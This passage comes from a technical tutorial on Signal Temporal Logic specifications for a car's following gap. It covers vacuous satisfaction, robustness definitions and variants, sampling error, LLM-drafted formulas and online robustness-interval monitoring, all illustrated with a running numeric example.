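A satisfiability solver can also search for bad traces. Given φ ∧ F[0,6](d ≤ 0), it returns a trace that satisfies φ and includes a crash, if one exists. To compare two drafts of a formula, an engineer can use the solver to look for a trace that satisfies one draft and violates the other. If none exists in either direction, the drafts mean the same thing. The solver does not model the car's motion, so unless someone adds limits on motion, it may return a trace in which the gap jumps from 12 m to 0 in one sample. Testing is needed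 to find out whether the actual car can produce a bad trace.

### Vacuous satisfaction

A set of requirements can be consistent even if one of them can only be satisfied vacuously. Suppose someone adds G[0,6](d ≤ 8) to φ so that other cars don't cut in. A steady gap of 7 m satisfies both formulas, so a consistency check passes. But the gap can no longer return to 10 m, so the recovery rule in φ now acts as a ban on gaps below 5 m between t = 0 and t = 4. Every run that complies does so vacuously, because it never triggers the recovery requirement.

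A designer can detect this by adding the "if" part to the set as a separate requirement, here F[0,4](d < 5), and rerunning the satisfiability check. If the enlarged set is unsatisfiable, the "if" part can never occur in a compliant run. Dokhanchi and colleagues built automatic vacuity checks into a framework for debugging STL. Their framework must first translate the formulas into another logic, and Melani and colleagues suggest that their own solver could check for vacuity without this computationally demanding step.

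Vacuous satisfaction is more common in test data, where the formula is fine but the tests never make its "if" part true. Counting how often that part was true detects the problem. In the running example, it was true at one of the five moments that φ covers. If the gap at t = 3 had been 5 m instead of 4 m, the count would have been zero and φ would still have been true.

These counts can change how a satisfaction rate should be interpreted. Suppose φ holds in 990 of 1,000 simulated runs, a satisfaction rate of 99%. If the gap fell below 5 m in only 20 of the 1,000 runs, all ten violations occurred in those 20, so the car recovered in time in only half of the runs that tested its recovery.

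Only moments inside the outer window count, so a gap of 3 m at t = 5 doesn't trigger φ. Consecutive samples below 5 m belong to the same close approach, so counting samples overstates the evidence from one long incident. If the count is zero, more runs of the same kind are unlikely to help, so the tester should set up a scenario that forces a close approach, for instance by making the car ahead brake.

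### Changing the constants

φ contains four numbers that somebody chose. Changing one at a time and evaluating φ again shows which of them affect the verdict. For the running example the results are as follows.

| Constant | Value in φ | Effect of changing it on the example signal |
|---|---|---|
| gap that triggers the rule | 5 m | true up to 7 m, false above that; vacuously true at 4 m or less |
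| gap to recover to | 10 m | true up to 11 m, false above that |
| time allowed for recovery | 2 s | false at 1 s |
| end of the outer window | 4 s | always true, but vacuously so if the window ends before 3 s |

Each of the first three numbers has a nearby value that reverses the verdict, so each needs a written justification. Extending the outer window changes nothing on this signal, but the crash trace satisfies the formula because of the 4 s. If a constant appears to have no effect, probably no trace tests it, so the writer should repeat these changes on the whole collection of traces.

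Adjusting a constant can also hide a structural mistake. With the trigger at 7 m instead of 5 m, φ still accepts the example and now rejects the crash trace 12, 12, 12, 9, 6, 3, 0, because the 6 m gap at t = 4 triggers the rule. But a car that closes slightly faster, as in 12, 12, 12, 12, 8, 4, 0, still crashes and still satisfies the formula. Loosening constants until all the recorded data passes turns the formula into a description of what the car already does.

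### Formulas drafted by language models

Engineers increasingly use software to write the first draft of a formula from a natural-language requirement. Older translators relied on fixed patterns or restricted English, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) lists large language models as the most common approach now. Translation also requires converting units, so "within half an hour" has to become 1,800 seconds, "10,000 ft" 3,048 metres, and "200 knots" 102.89 metres per second.

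In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to call separate tools for such conversions and then assemble the formula. They also built a benchmark of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, 73% of which need some calculation. Their main score is based on whether the model's formula has the same structure as a reference formula, with every operator, predicate and number matching. Terms joined by "and" or "or" can be in any order, and numbers can differ slightly. A formula with the right meaning can therefore count as wrong if it is written in a different form. To see how much this matters, people judged the meaning of 100 randomly chosen English outputs from each of three systems.

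| System | Structural match, benchmark in English | Judged correct by people, 100 English cases | Structural match, about 200 human-written requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 51% |

Most of the small model's lead on the benchmark disappears when people judge the meaning, which suggests that training mainly taught it the benchmark's preferred form. With 100 cases, a three-point difference could easily be chance. Even the best systems in this comparison got the meaning wrong in nearly half of the cases, and people made that judgement by reading the formulas. On an older and simpler benchmark, Claude Opus 4.7 matched the reference 66% of the time, GPT-5.4 52%, and a version of the small model trained for that task 81%. These models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

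Automatic checks catch only some of the errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a system that translates English into LTL and repairs grammatical mistakes. Of its outputs, 93.7% were well formed and 86.2% were also satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula. At least 58% therefore passed every automatic check but had the wrong meaning. An engineer who approves such drafts by reading them is in much the same position as the participants in Siu and colleagues' study.

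A safer way to use a language model is to ask it for several drafts, find a trace on which they disagree, and ask the user whether that trace should be allowed. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops this kind of questioning for a version of LTL on finite traces. In its example, a user wants a rule about pickups and deliveries, and starts by accepting a pickup followed by a delivery and rejecting a pickup and a delivery at the same moment. The program's current guess is that every pickup has a delivery at some later point. It then shows the user two pickups followed by a single delivery, which this guess allows and another candidate forbids. The user rejects the trace, and the program drops every candidate that allows it, including its current guess.

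For the car, suppose one draft is φ and another, G[0,4]((d < 5) → F[0,1] G[0,1](d ≥ 10)), requires the gap to stay at 10 m or more for a second once it has recovered. The trace 12, 4, 10, 4, 10, 4, 10 satisfies φ but violates the stricter draft, so the engineer only has to say whether such driving is acceptable. However, these questions can only reveal differences between the candidates. Both drafts check for close approaches only up to t = 4, so both accept the trace that ends in a crash, and the engineer would never be asked about it.

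## Computing robustness and reading the number

The running example satisfies φ because the gap recovers to 11 m at t = 5. A recovery to 10.01 m would satisfy it too, but then a tiny sensor error could reverse the verdict. *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) shows the same problem with a requirement of the same form as φ, that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals satisfy this requirement, but one only barely does, and a little noise makes it fail. Robustness is a signed number that distinguishes barely satisfying a requirement from satisfying it comfortably.

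### The recursive definition

Ahmad (2026), in *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, credits the standard definition of robustness to Donzé and Maler and to Fainekos and Pappas. The definition follows the grammar of the formula, and ρ(φ, t) denotes the robustness of formula φ at time t.

- For a predicate, ρ is the margin at t, which is d − 10 for d ≥ 10 and 5 − d for d < 5.
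- ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t).
- ρ(φ₁ ∧ φ₂, t) is the smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t), and ρ(φ₁ ∨ φ₂, t) is the larger.
- ρ(G[a,b] φ, t) is the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b.
- ρ(F[a,b] φ, t) is the maximum over the same t′.
- For φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, take each t′ from t + a to t + b and find the smallest of ρ(φ₂, t′) and all the values ρ(φ₁, t″) with t″ strictly between t and t′. The robustness is the largest of these results.

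"If A then B" means ¬A ∨ B, so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t). For the running example, this gives the following values inside the outer G.

| t (s) | d (m) | margin for "not below 5": d − 5 | best margin d − 10 from t to t + 2 | larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

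The outer G takes the minimum of 7, 5, 2, 1 and 3, so the robustness of φ is 1. This value comes from one sample, the 11 m gap at t = 5, which is 1 m above the 10 m threshold. If that gap were 9 m, the entry for t = 3 and the robustness would both be −1. A log should record the deciding sample and predicate next to the robustness value, because an engineer can act on "1 m, from d ≥ 10 at t = 5" much more easily than on "1".

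Robustness also depends on which endpoints "until" includes. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) includes the starting moment t among the times when φ₁ counts. For (d < 10) U[0,4] (d ≥ 10) at t = 1, where the gap is exactly 10 m, the strict rule gives a robustness of 1, from the recovery at t = 5. Zhang and colleagues' rule gives 0, because the margin of d < 10 at t = 1 is 0.

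### What the number guarantees

A positive robustness means that the formula holds, and a negative one means that it fails, a result known as the soundness theorem. This follows from how robustness is computed. "And" and G take a minimum, which is positive only if every value is positive, while "or" and F take a maximum, which is positive if at least one value is.

A formula with a robustness of 0 may be true or false. If the gap at t = 5 were exactly 10 m, φ would hold with a robustness of 0. Replacing d ≥ 10 with d > 10 would make φ false but leave the robustness at 0, because both predicates have the margin d − 10. Some papers resolve this by convention. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning*, count a formula as satisfied only if its robustness is above zero, so a recovery to exactly 10 m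 would be a failure. Under that convention, a signal for which φ has a robustness of 0 satisfies neither φ nor ¬φ.

Changes to the gap cannot reverse the verdict if every sample changes by less than the absolute value of the robustness. If every sample changes by less than δ, then every margin does too, and so does the robustness, because a sign change, a minimum or a maximum never enlarges the biggest change among its inputs. In the running example, each recorded gap could be wrong by anything less than 1 m, in either direction, and φ would still hold for the true gaps. Fainekos and Pappas point out that if a model shows that all runs from nearby starting points stay within δ of a recorded run, and that run has a robustness above δ, then all of those runs satisfy the formula.

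This guarantee only covers changes in value at fixed times, so it doesn't cover a recovery that arrives a second late. It also requires each margin to change no faster than the signal, which is true of d ≥ 10 but not of a two-second headway rule, d ≥ 2v, with v in m/s. At 50 m and 20 m/s, the headway margin is 10. But if the gap is really 3.4 m shorter and the speed 3.4 m/s higher, the car needs 46.8 m and has 46.6 m, so errors of 3.4 break the rule despite the margin of 10. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this by defining the margin as the distance from the current point to the boundary of the region where the predicate is true. For a linear predicate, this is the raw margin divided by the length of its coefficient vector, here 10/√5, or about 4.5. Ahmad and Wang and colleagues use the raw margin, so their numbers need this correction before they can be read as tolerances.

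### The signed distance

Fainekos and Pappas also define the exact tolerance as the distance from the recorded signal to the edge of the set of all signals that satisfy the formula, counted as positive inside the set and negative outside. The distance between two signals is the largest difference between them at any instant. They call this signed distance to the edge the robustness degree and the recursive value the robustness estimate. Computing the degree requires the whole set of satisfying signals, which is rarely practical. The estimate needs only the recorded signal, and they prove that its absolute value is never larger than that of the degree, so it can understate the tolerance.

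In their example, a signal x stays at 0 and must always satisfy "−1 < x < 2 or −2 < x < 1". Any x between −2 and 2 satisfies this, so the signed distance is 2. But the recursive value is 1, because x is 1 away from the nearest edge of each region and the maximum of 1 and 1 is 1. The recursive value can even be 0 for a formula that is always true. The formula "d < 5 or d ≥ 5" holds for every gap d, so no disturbance can make it false, yet at d = 5 both margins are 0 and so is their maximum.

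Fainekos and Pappas prove that the two values agree when a signal satisfies a formula built only from predicates, "and" and G, or violates one built only from predicates, "or" and F. φ belongs to neither class, but its robustness is still exact because, once the negation is worked out, each of its predicates has the form gap ≥ c for some constant c. Lowering the whole trace by ε therefore lowers every margin, and the robustness, by exactly ε. In the running example, lowering the trace by slightly more than 1 m violates φ, so 1 m is the true tolerance.

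### Computation cost

Evaluating F[0,2] directly takes three samples for each moment of the running example. In an hour of data at 100 samples a second, each two-second window contains 201 samples, so the direct method reads about 72 million values. A sliding-window algorithm avoids most of this work by keeping a queue of samples that could still become the maximum. When a new sample arrives, the algorithm deletes from the back of the queue every sample no larger than the new one, because the new one will stay in the window longer. It also deletes the front sample if that has left the window. The sample at the front is then the maximum.

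After the sample at t = 4, the queue for the running example contains the 7 from t = 2 and the 6 from t = 4. When the 11 arrives at t = 5, the 7 has left the window and the 11 removes the 6, so 11 is the new maximum. Each sample enters the queue once and leaves it at most once, so the hour of data takes about a million steps, however long the window is. Reversing the comparison gives the minima for G.

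This method's running time is proportional to the number of operators times the number of samples. Ahmad states the same running time for formulas without "until". Fainekos and Pappas's own program, TaLiRo, reads the trace one sample at a time and rewrites the formula into whatever must still hold from the next sample on. They left its theoretical complexity as an open problem. If a predicate describes a complicated region rather than a threshold, finding the distance to its boundary may require solving an optimisation problem at every sample, which can take longer than computing all the minima and maxima.

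### Between the samples

The robustness of 1 applies to seven samples. If straight lines join them, φ is false, as the first section showed, and the robustness is −0.25. The worst moment is t = 2.75, when the gap is 4.75 m, and two seconds later it has only reached 9.75 m. If the gap instead holds each sampled value until the next sample, the robustness is 1 again. *Temporal Logic Robustness for General Signal Classes* also finds this sensitivity in controllers that receive samples over a limited communication link, where the way a receiver reconstructs the signal can determine whether control succeeds or ends in a crash.

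A limit on how fast the signal can change turns the sampled value into a statement about the continuous signal. Suppose the gap changes by at most L metres per second and the samples are Δ seconds apart. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the sampled and continuous robustness then differ by at most LΔ, provided that Δ is constant and divides every time bound in the formula and that the recording is long enough or every window starts at 0. φ meets these conditions with one-second sampling. (Formulas with "until" first need a slightly stricter version of that operator.)

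The steepest line in the example rises at 5 m/s, so the continuous robustness lies between 1 − 5 = −4 and 1 + 5 = 6. This range includes the true value of −0.25 but doesn't show whether φ holds. Sampling the same lines 100 times a second gives a robustness of −0.25 with an error of at most 0.05, which proves that φ fails. When a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 108 km/h, the gap shrinks by 30 m every second. Even at ten samples a second, the error bound is 3 m, so a sampled robustness of 1 m doesn't show whether the continuous signal satisfies the specification.

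The limit L can come from physics or from data. Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, note that any signal with a bounded rate of change qualifies and that optimisation methods can estimate the bound from recorded values. But an estimate from sparse samples is risky, because a fast swing between two samples does not show up in either one.

Irregular sampling can also leave a time window with no samples. If this happens with G[1,2](d ≥ 5), the minimum is taken over an empty set and is +∞ by convention, so the formula appears to hold with unlimited tolerance. For irregular samples, Fainekos and Pappas tighten the formula's time windows and require the longest step to be less than a third of the shortest window, so for φ it must be less than two-thirds of a second.

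### The choice of units

φ only contains gaps in metres. A formula that mixes quantities has to compare margins in different units, and the minimum does this without any conversion. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h and at least 10 m behind the car ahead, and it drives at 108 km/h with a gap of 15 m. The gap margin is 5. The speed margin is 12 in km/h, so the robustness is 5 and the gap decides it. In m/s the speed margin is 3.3, so the robustness is 3.3 and the speed decides it.

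The verdict is the same in both cases, since changing units never changes the sign of the robustness. But a program that tries to raise the robustness will first open the gap if the speed is in km/h, and will first slow down if it is in m/s. The units also change the tolerances. With km/h, the requirement still holds under any errors below 5 km/h in speed and 5 m in the gap. With m/s, it still holds under any errors below 3.3 m/s (12 km/h) and 3.3 m. Both statements are correct, but these pairs of tolerances result from the units and were not chosen deliberately.

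*Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control* (Bernini, Bessa and colleagues, 2021) describes this mismatch of dimensions and magnitudes as well known, but it is easy to overlook when a report gives one robustness figure for a formula about speeds, distances and angles. Without the units and scales of every predicate, a reader can use only the sign of that figure.

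### Masking

A minimum depends only on its smallest value and a maximum only on its largest, so the other values can change without affecting the robustness. This is called masking. All of the following traces have a robustness of exactly 1 for φ.

| Gap from t = 0 to t = 6 (m) | Conduct | What sets the value |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 7, 4, 6, 11, 13 | one close approach, then recovery | 11 m at t = 5 |
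| 12, 10, 7, 0.5, 6, 11, 13 | near-collision, then recovery | 11 m at t = 5 |
| 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | close following throughout | 6 m, at every moment up to t = 4 |
| 4, 11, 4, 11, 4, 11, 4 | repeated close approaches | the recoveries to 11 m |
| 12, 12, 12, 9, 6, 3, 0 | collision | 6 m at t = 4 |

In the second trace, the robustness of the "if … then" part at t = 3 is the larger of −4.5 and 1, so it doesn't reflect how close the car came to a collision. The fourth trace's score doesn't reflect how often the car comes close, because it is a minimum. Nor does the number show that the third trace satisfies φ vacuously. The last trace, which exposed φ's missing collision clause in the previous section, scores no worse than the safe recovery. Robustness measures how far a trace is from changing the verdict on the formula as written, so a high value cannot make up for a faulty formula.

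Masking also affects correct and very simple formulas. In Ahmad's example, a robot must stay at least 1 m away from an obstacle. One trajectory keeps a distance of 1.01 m at every step, and another keeps 5 m except for a single step at 1.01 m. Both have a robustness of 0.01.

The easiest remedy is to keep the definition and also print the values inside the outer operator. For the first trace in the table, these are 7, 5, 2, 1 and 3, while for the car that stays at 6 m they are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The smallest gap and the number of close approaches provide most of the remaining information. A monitor that runs alongside the system has a related problem because the first violation hides later ones.

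However, a program that searches for a better trajectory can't use such a table. It needs a single number that depends on more of the signal, so researchers have developed several variants of robustness, only some of which keep the sign guarantee.

### Scaled predicates

Dividing each margin by a scale with the same unit removes the dependence on units. A natural scale is the error an engineer expects in the signal. If the speed could be wrong by 2 km/h and the gap by 0.5 m, the margins in the earlier example become 12/2 = 6 and 5/0.5 = 10, and converting the speed to m/s changes neither. For predicates that each compare one signal with a threshold, a result above 1 means no error within the stated limits can reverse the verdict.

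Another option is to divide each margin by its threshold, which gives 0.1 for the speed and 0.5 for the gap. Ahmad normalises every predicate to a range from −1 to 1. An engineer can also multiply margins by weights to give some requirements more influence. All of these methods preserve the sign as long as every scale and weight is positive. They don't prevent masking, because the minimum is still a single value, and a badly chosen weight can make a trivial requirement mask an important one.

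### Smooth minimum and maximum

The ordinary minimum responds to one sample, and its slope jumps when another sample takes over as the smallest. A common replacement is the log-sum-exp formula, in which β is a positive constant:

smin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −(1/β) ln(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

The smooth minimum is never above the true minimum and is at most ln(n)/β below it. The matching smooth maximum is never below the true maximum and is at most ln(n)/β above it. Wang and colleagues give the bound for the maximum, and reversing signs gives the bound for the minimum.

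For the values 7, 5, 2, 1 and 3, the smooth minimum is 0.58 with β = 1 and almost exactly 1, the true minimum, with β = 10. A large β makes the approximation accurate but brings back most of the true minimum's sharpness. Keeping the error below 0.1 m over 1,000 samples requires a β of about 69. β has a unit, so the same number smooths much less when the gap is measured in centimetres instead of metres.

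Smoothing can give robustness the wrong sign when the true value is near zero, because the smooth minimum is too low and the smooth maximum is too high. Five margins of 0.1 m satisfy a G (always) formula, but with β = 1 their smooth minimum is 0.1 − ln 5, or about −1.5. A gap of 9.5 m at all three samples violates F[0,2](d ≥ 10), but the smooth maximum with the same β is −0.5 + ln 3, or about 0.6. The second error is worse for safety because it gives a violation a positive score.

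The errors add up through the nested operators. In φ, the F covers three samples, the "if … then" has two parts and the outer G covers five moments. The smooth value can therefore be too high by up to (ln 3 + ln 2)/β and too low by up to ln(5)/β. With β = 10, a result above 0.18 proves that φ holds and a result below −0.16 proves that it fails. A designer can ensure that a positive result always means the formula holds by subtracting ln(n)/β from each smooth maximum, once the formula's negations apply only to predicates. The corrected value never exceeds the ordinary robustness, but it will be negative for some signals that satisfy the formula.

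### Averages

Replacing the minimum with a plain mean uses every sample, but the sign no longer reliably indicates whether φ is true. For the trace 12, 10, 7, 4, 6, 9, 13, which recovers too late, the values inside the outer G are 7, 5, 2, −1 and 3. Their mean is 3.2, although φ is false.

Ahmad's dissertation develops a more careful version, arithmetic-geometric mean robustness, which Mehdipour and colleagues introduced in 2019. It works with normalised margins r₁, …, r_N. For "and" and G, the rule is:

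- if every rᵢ is positive, multiply all the values 1 + rᵢ together, take the N-th root and subtract 1;
- otherwise, add up the negative rᵢ and divide by N.

The rules for "or" and F are the mirror image. If every value is negative, the result is 1 minus the N-th root of the product of the values 1 − rᵢ. Otherwise, it is the sum of the positive values divided by N. A single negative value makes a G negative and a single positive value makes an F positive, so the signs match those of ordinary robustness.

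Under the requirement G[0,4](d ≥ 5), five successive gaps of 6 m score 0.05, while gaps of 15, 15, 6, 15 and 15 m score 0.40. Both sequences have an ordinary robustness of 1 m. The scores use margins divided by 20 m, without the extra factor of one half that Ahmad applies. *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic* (Ahmad, Vasile and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar separation in a related logic for sequences of tasks, where two traces with the same ordinary robustness of 0.099 had averaged values of 0.061 and 0.010.

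Some evidence suggests that averaging helps in a search. In one of Ahmad's simulations, a wheeled robot had to reach two regions in turn while avoiding an obstacle. A planner guided by ordinary robustness failed to find a path that satisfied the specification, while two planners guided by the averaged measure succeeded. On a robot arm with seven joints, one of the two averaging planners also stalled, so part of the benefit depends on how the planner combines competing goals.

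The magnitude of an averaged score no longer guarantees that the signal can change by that much without changing the verdict. The score of 0.40 corresponds to 8 m on the 20 m scale, but lowering the middle gap by slightly more than 1 m violates the requirement. The score also jumps at the boundary between satisfaction and violation, dropping from 0.38 to −0.0001 when the middle gap falls from 5.01 to 4.99 m. A violation counts for less in a longer recording. If all other samples comply, one sample with a gap of 0 gives a score of −0.05 among five samples and −0.00025 among a thousand. Averaging over an F also rewards staying at a goal, even when the specification requires only one visit.

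### Tolerance in time

*Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) describes ordinary robustness as the uncertainty in a signal's value that a formula tolerates at each point in time. Time robustness measures how far the signal can shift earlier or later before the verdict changes. Wang and colleagues give it a plus sign if the formula holds and a minus sign if it fails. A nonzero value therefore shows whether the formula holds, while zero means that even the smallest shift could change the verdict.

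The formula F[4,6](d ≥ 10) requires the gap to be at least 10 m at some moment between 4 and 6 s. In the running example, the samples in this window are 6, 11 and 13, so the ordinary robustness is 3. If the signal is delayed by one second, the samples are 4, 6 and 11, and the robustness is 1. With a two-second delay, they are 7, 4 and 6, and the robustness is −3. The signal therefore still satisfies the formula after a delay of one second, but not two.

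Wang and colleagues also combine the two kinds of tolerance by taking the lowest ordinary robustness over all delays up to a limit δ. Here this value is 1 for δ = 1 s and −3 for δ = 2 s. If it is positive, the formula holds, because the delays include zero, but a negative value only proves that the formula fails for at least one delay.

Shifting the whole signal does not test the deadline in φ, because the close approach and the recovery move together. If we fill the missing samples with the first and last gaps, as Wang and colleagues suggest, φ holds for every shift in either direction, so its time robustness is unlimited. Yet delaying only the recovery by one second violates φ. Shortening the deadline, as in the previous section, measures the slack before the deadline directly and shows that the running example has no spare sample.

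| Measure | Does a positive value prove that the formula holds? | Does a negative value prove that it fails? | Meaning of the magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary robustness | yes | yes | safe tolerance on signal values |
| positively scaled or weighted predicates | yes | yes | tolerance relative to the chosen scales |
| log-sum-exp | only beyond the error bound | only beyond the error bound | ordinary robustness, within the error bound |
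| plain mean | not in general | not in general | average margin |
| arithmetic-geometric mean | yes | yes | a score for comparing traces |
| time robustness | yes | yes | tolerated shift of the whole signal |
| lowest robustness over delays up to δ | yes | no | tolerance on values under every delay up to δ |

A designer who optimises one of the variants can still compute the ordinary robustness of the final trajectory. This takes one more pass over the data and restores the sign guarantee and a tolerance in the signal's units.

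## Monitoring the formula while the system runs

At t = 3 in the running example, the gap is 4 m, and whether φ holds depends on the next two samples. An online monitor, which receives samples one at a time while the system runs, can't yet return true or false at that point, so it needs a third verdict, "unknown".

### The robustness interval

Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, attach numbers to this uncertainty. They call any full signal that starts with the samples seen so far a completion. The robustness interval [ℓ, u] runs from the lowest robustness that a completion can have to the highest. A monitor computes it with the recursion from the previous section, applied to pairs of bounds:

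- For a predicate at a time the monitor has already seen, both bounds equal the margin. For a future time, they are the smallest and largest margins that the signal's range allows.
- ¬φ turns [ℓ, u] into [−u, −ℓ].
- "And" and G take the minimum of the lower bounds and the minimum of the upper bounds. "Or" and F take the two maxima.
- "Until" applies its usual rule once to the lower bounds and once to the upper bounds.

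Suppose the gap is always between 0 and 50 m. At an unseen moment, the margin for d ≥ 10 is then between −10 and 40, and the margin for "not below 5" is between −5 and 45. The table shows how the interval for φ changes, along with the two "if … then" entries inside the outer G that take longest to settle.

| Latest sample | Gap (m) | Entry for t = 3 | Entry for t = 4 | Interval for φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
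| t = 0 | 12 | [−5, 45] | [−5, 45] | [−5, 40] |
| t = 1 | 10 | [−5, 45] | [−5, 45] | [−5, 40] |
| t = 2 | 7 | [−5, 45] | [−5, 45] | [−5, 7] |
| t = 3 | 4 | [−1, 40] | [−5, 45] | [−5, 5] |
| t = 4 | 6 | [−1, 40] | [1, 40] | [−1, 2] |
| t = 5 | 11 | [1, 1] | [1, 40] | [1, 1] |

After t = 4, the robustness is known only to lie between −1 and 2. The lower bound comes from the close approach at t = 3, which still needs a recovery. The upper bound comes from the 7 m gap at t = 2, and no later sample can raise it. The 11 m gap at t = 5 fixes the entry for t = 3 at 1 and ensures that the entry for t = 4 is at least 1. The robustness is therefore 1 whatever the gap is at t = 6, and the monitor can return this value one second before the horizon ends.

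This recursion can give too wide an interval if a formula uses the same future sample twice, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that the result is exact. For "d < 5 or d ≥ 5" at an unseen moment, it gives [−5, 45], but the robustness of that formula is never below 0. The wider interval is safe because it still contains every possible value, but it can delay a verdict. For φ the interval is exact, because a larger gap never lowers the robustness. Setting all future gaps to 0 m gives the lower bound, and setting them to 50 m gives the upper bound.

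### Reading the two bounds

Every completion violates the formula if the upper bound is below zero and satisfies it if the lower bound is above zero. If zero lies strictly between the bounds, the recursion has not determined the verdict.

A negative lower bound is a poor trigger for an alarm, because it means only that a violation is possible. In the running example, the alarm would sound at t = 0, with a gap of 12 m, because the cars could in principle touch a second later. For a formula that starts with G, the lower bound cannot exceed the worst possible margin at any moment the monitor has not yet seen, so it usually remains negative until the end of the window. If the monitor has no range for the signal, the lower bound is −∞.

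An alarm on the upper bound has no false positives if the data are right, but it comes late. If the gap at t = 5 were 9 m instead of 11 m, the upper bound would drop from 2 to −1 just as the deadline expired. The earlier value of 2 gave no warning because it came from the 7 m gap at t = 2, not from the unfinished recovery.

The monitor can warn earlier if it rules out some futures. The interval above allows the gap to jump from 6 m to 50 m in one second. If the gap can change by at most 3 m per second, as in the first five samples, then the 6 m gap at t = 4 can't exceed 9 m at t = 5, and the interval at t = 4 is already [−1, −1]. The monitor detects the violation a second earlier, but still too late to prevent it. Other monitors fill in the future with a predicted trajectory. Deshmukh and colleagues caution that the resulting value "cannot be formally trusted" while data are missing. The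 section on shielding with predictions covers how to measure the prediction error.

### The online algorithm

Recomputing everything at each sample would repeat most of the work. Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this by keeping intermediate results:

1. The program breaks the formula into a tree, with the outermost operator at the top and the predicates at the bottom.
2. It works out when each part matters. In φ, the predicate d < 5 matters from t = 0 to t = 4, and d ≥ 10 matters from t = 0 to t = 6.
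3. It keeps a list for each part, with one interval for each relevant time.
4. When a sample arrives, it replaces the unknown interval in each predicate's list with the measured margin, unless the sample falls outside the times that matter for that predicate.
5. It then moves up the tree and updates only the parts whose inputs have changed. For G and F it uses the sliding-window method from the previous section, with one queue for the lower bounds and another for the upper bounds.
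6. The single entry at the top is the robustness interval.

When the 11 m sample arrives at t = 5, the list for d < 5 does not change. In the list for d ≥ 10, the entry for t = 5 changes from [−10, 40] to [1, 1]. The F entries for t = 3 and t = 4 were both [−4, 40], and they become [1, 1] and [1, 40] respectively. The "if … then" entries change accordingly, and the interval at the top of the tree becomes [1, 1].

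With bounded windows, the lists only have to cover the horizon. Unbounded operators would need ever-growing lists, but Deshmukh and colleagues show that several common patterns need only a short summary of the past. Take the untimed rule "whenever the gap is below 5 m, it is eventually at least 10 m". With p = d − 5 and q = d − 10, the monitor stores one number T, starting from the larger of p and q, and updates it at each later sample:

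T ← max(q, min(p, T))

T is the robustness of the recording so far, treated as if it ended now. On the running example, T takes the values 7, 5, 2, −1, −1, 1 and 3, turning negative during the close approach and positive again after the recovery. T does not bound what may happen later, so a negative value does not prove a violation. If the parts inside such a pattern have bounded windows of their own, the memory needed grows with the number of samples in the longest window. For a version of φ with no end time, sampled 100 times a second, that window holds about 200 samples.

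### Measured cost

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the algorithm by stopping simulations as soon as the verdict was certain. One test used an industrial model of a diesel engine that takes five seconds to simulate one second of operation. For each of five versions of its requirements, they ran 1,000 simulations, which took about 33 hours in total without early stopping. Early stopping saved between 8% and 22% of that time for four versions. For the fifth, they chose a time window that made early stopping impossible, and the monitor added about 0.2% to the running time.

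The other test graded students' robot controllers in simulation, and early stopping saved up to 24% of the simulation time. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the monitoring overhead as below 1%, but for a test called what_hill, the monitor used about 1,500 seconds, or roughly 10% of the simulation time, to save six minutes of simulation. An engineer should therefore time the actual formula before relying on an average.

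On a vehicle, the monitor has to finish its update before the next sample arrives. Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *MSTLO*, timed several kinds of online monitor on a fast laptop processor. For a formula with the same shape as φ and windows of 1,000 and 100 samples, a monitor that waits for the full horizon before computing the robustness took 0.29 microseconds per sample. One that returns true or false as soon as possible took 0.27 microseconds, and one that computes the robustness interval took 469 microseconds.

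The interval therefore takes about 1,600 times as long to compute here, although 0.47 milliseconds still fits easily between samples that arrive every 10 milliseconds. The sliding-window method helps less with intervals because their bounds overlap, so the program often has to search its whole list. In the benchmarks, the time to compute an interval grew in proportion to the window length for G and to its square for "until". An "until" with a 1,000-sample window took 2.7 milliseconds per sample. A vehicle's processor may be much slower than the laptop, and Thomsen and colleagues leave embedded platforms to future work.

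If nobody needs the robustness values, the early true/false verdict takes less computation. For the running example, it also becomes available at t = 5. Waiting for the full horizon is often fine for logging but can be too slow for an alarm. Thomsen and colleagues monitor a simulated incubator that must recover from a low temperature within 360 seconds, and the outer window of their formula adds another 30 seconds. A monitor that waits for the full horizon therefore reports on each moment six and a half minutes later.

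### How one violation hides the next

New samples can only rule out completions, so the upper bound never rises and the lower bound never falls, a property called monotonicity. Zhang and colleagues show the consequences with a vehicle that must keep its speed below 10 for 100 seconds. The upper bound starts at about 8, turns negative at t = 20, when the speed passes 10, and reaches −5 at t = 30. It then stays at −5, even though the speed is back within the limit by t = 35 and a second violation lasts from t = 40 to t = 45.

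The monitor's verdict on the formula is still correct, because a single violation breaks a rule that covers all 100 seconds. But a warning light for the driver has to show whether the car is going too fast now, and a test engineer usually wants to count the violations.

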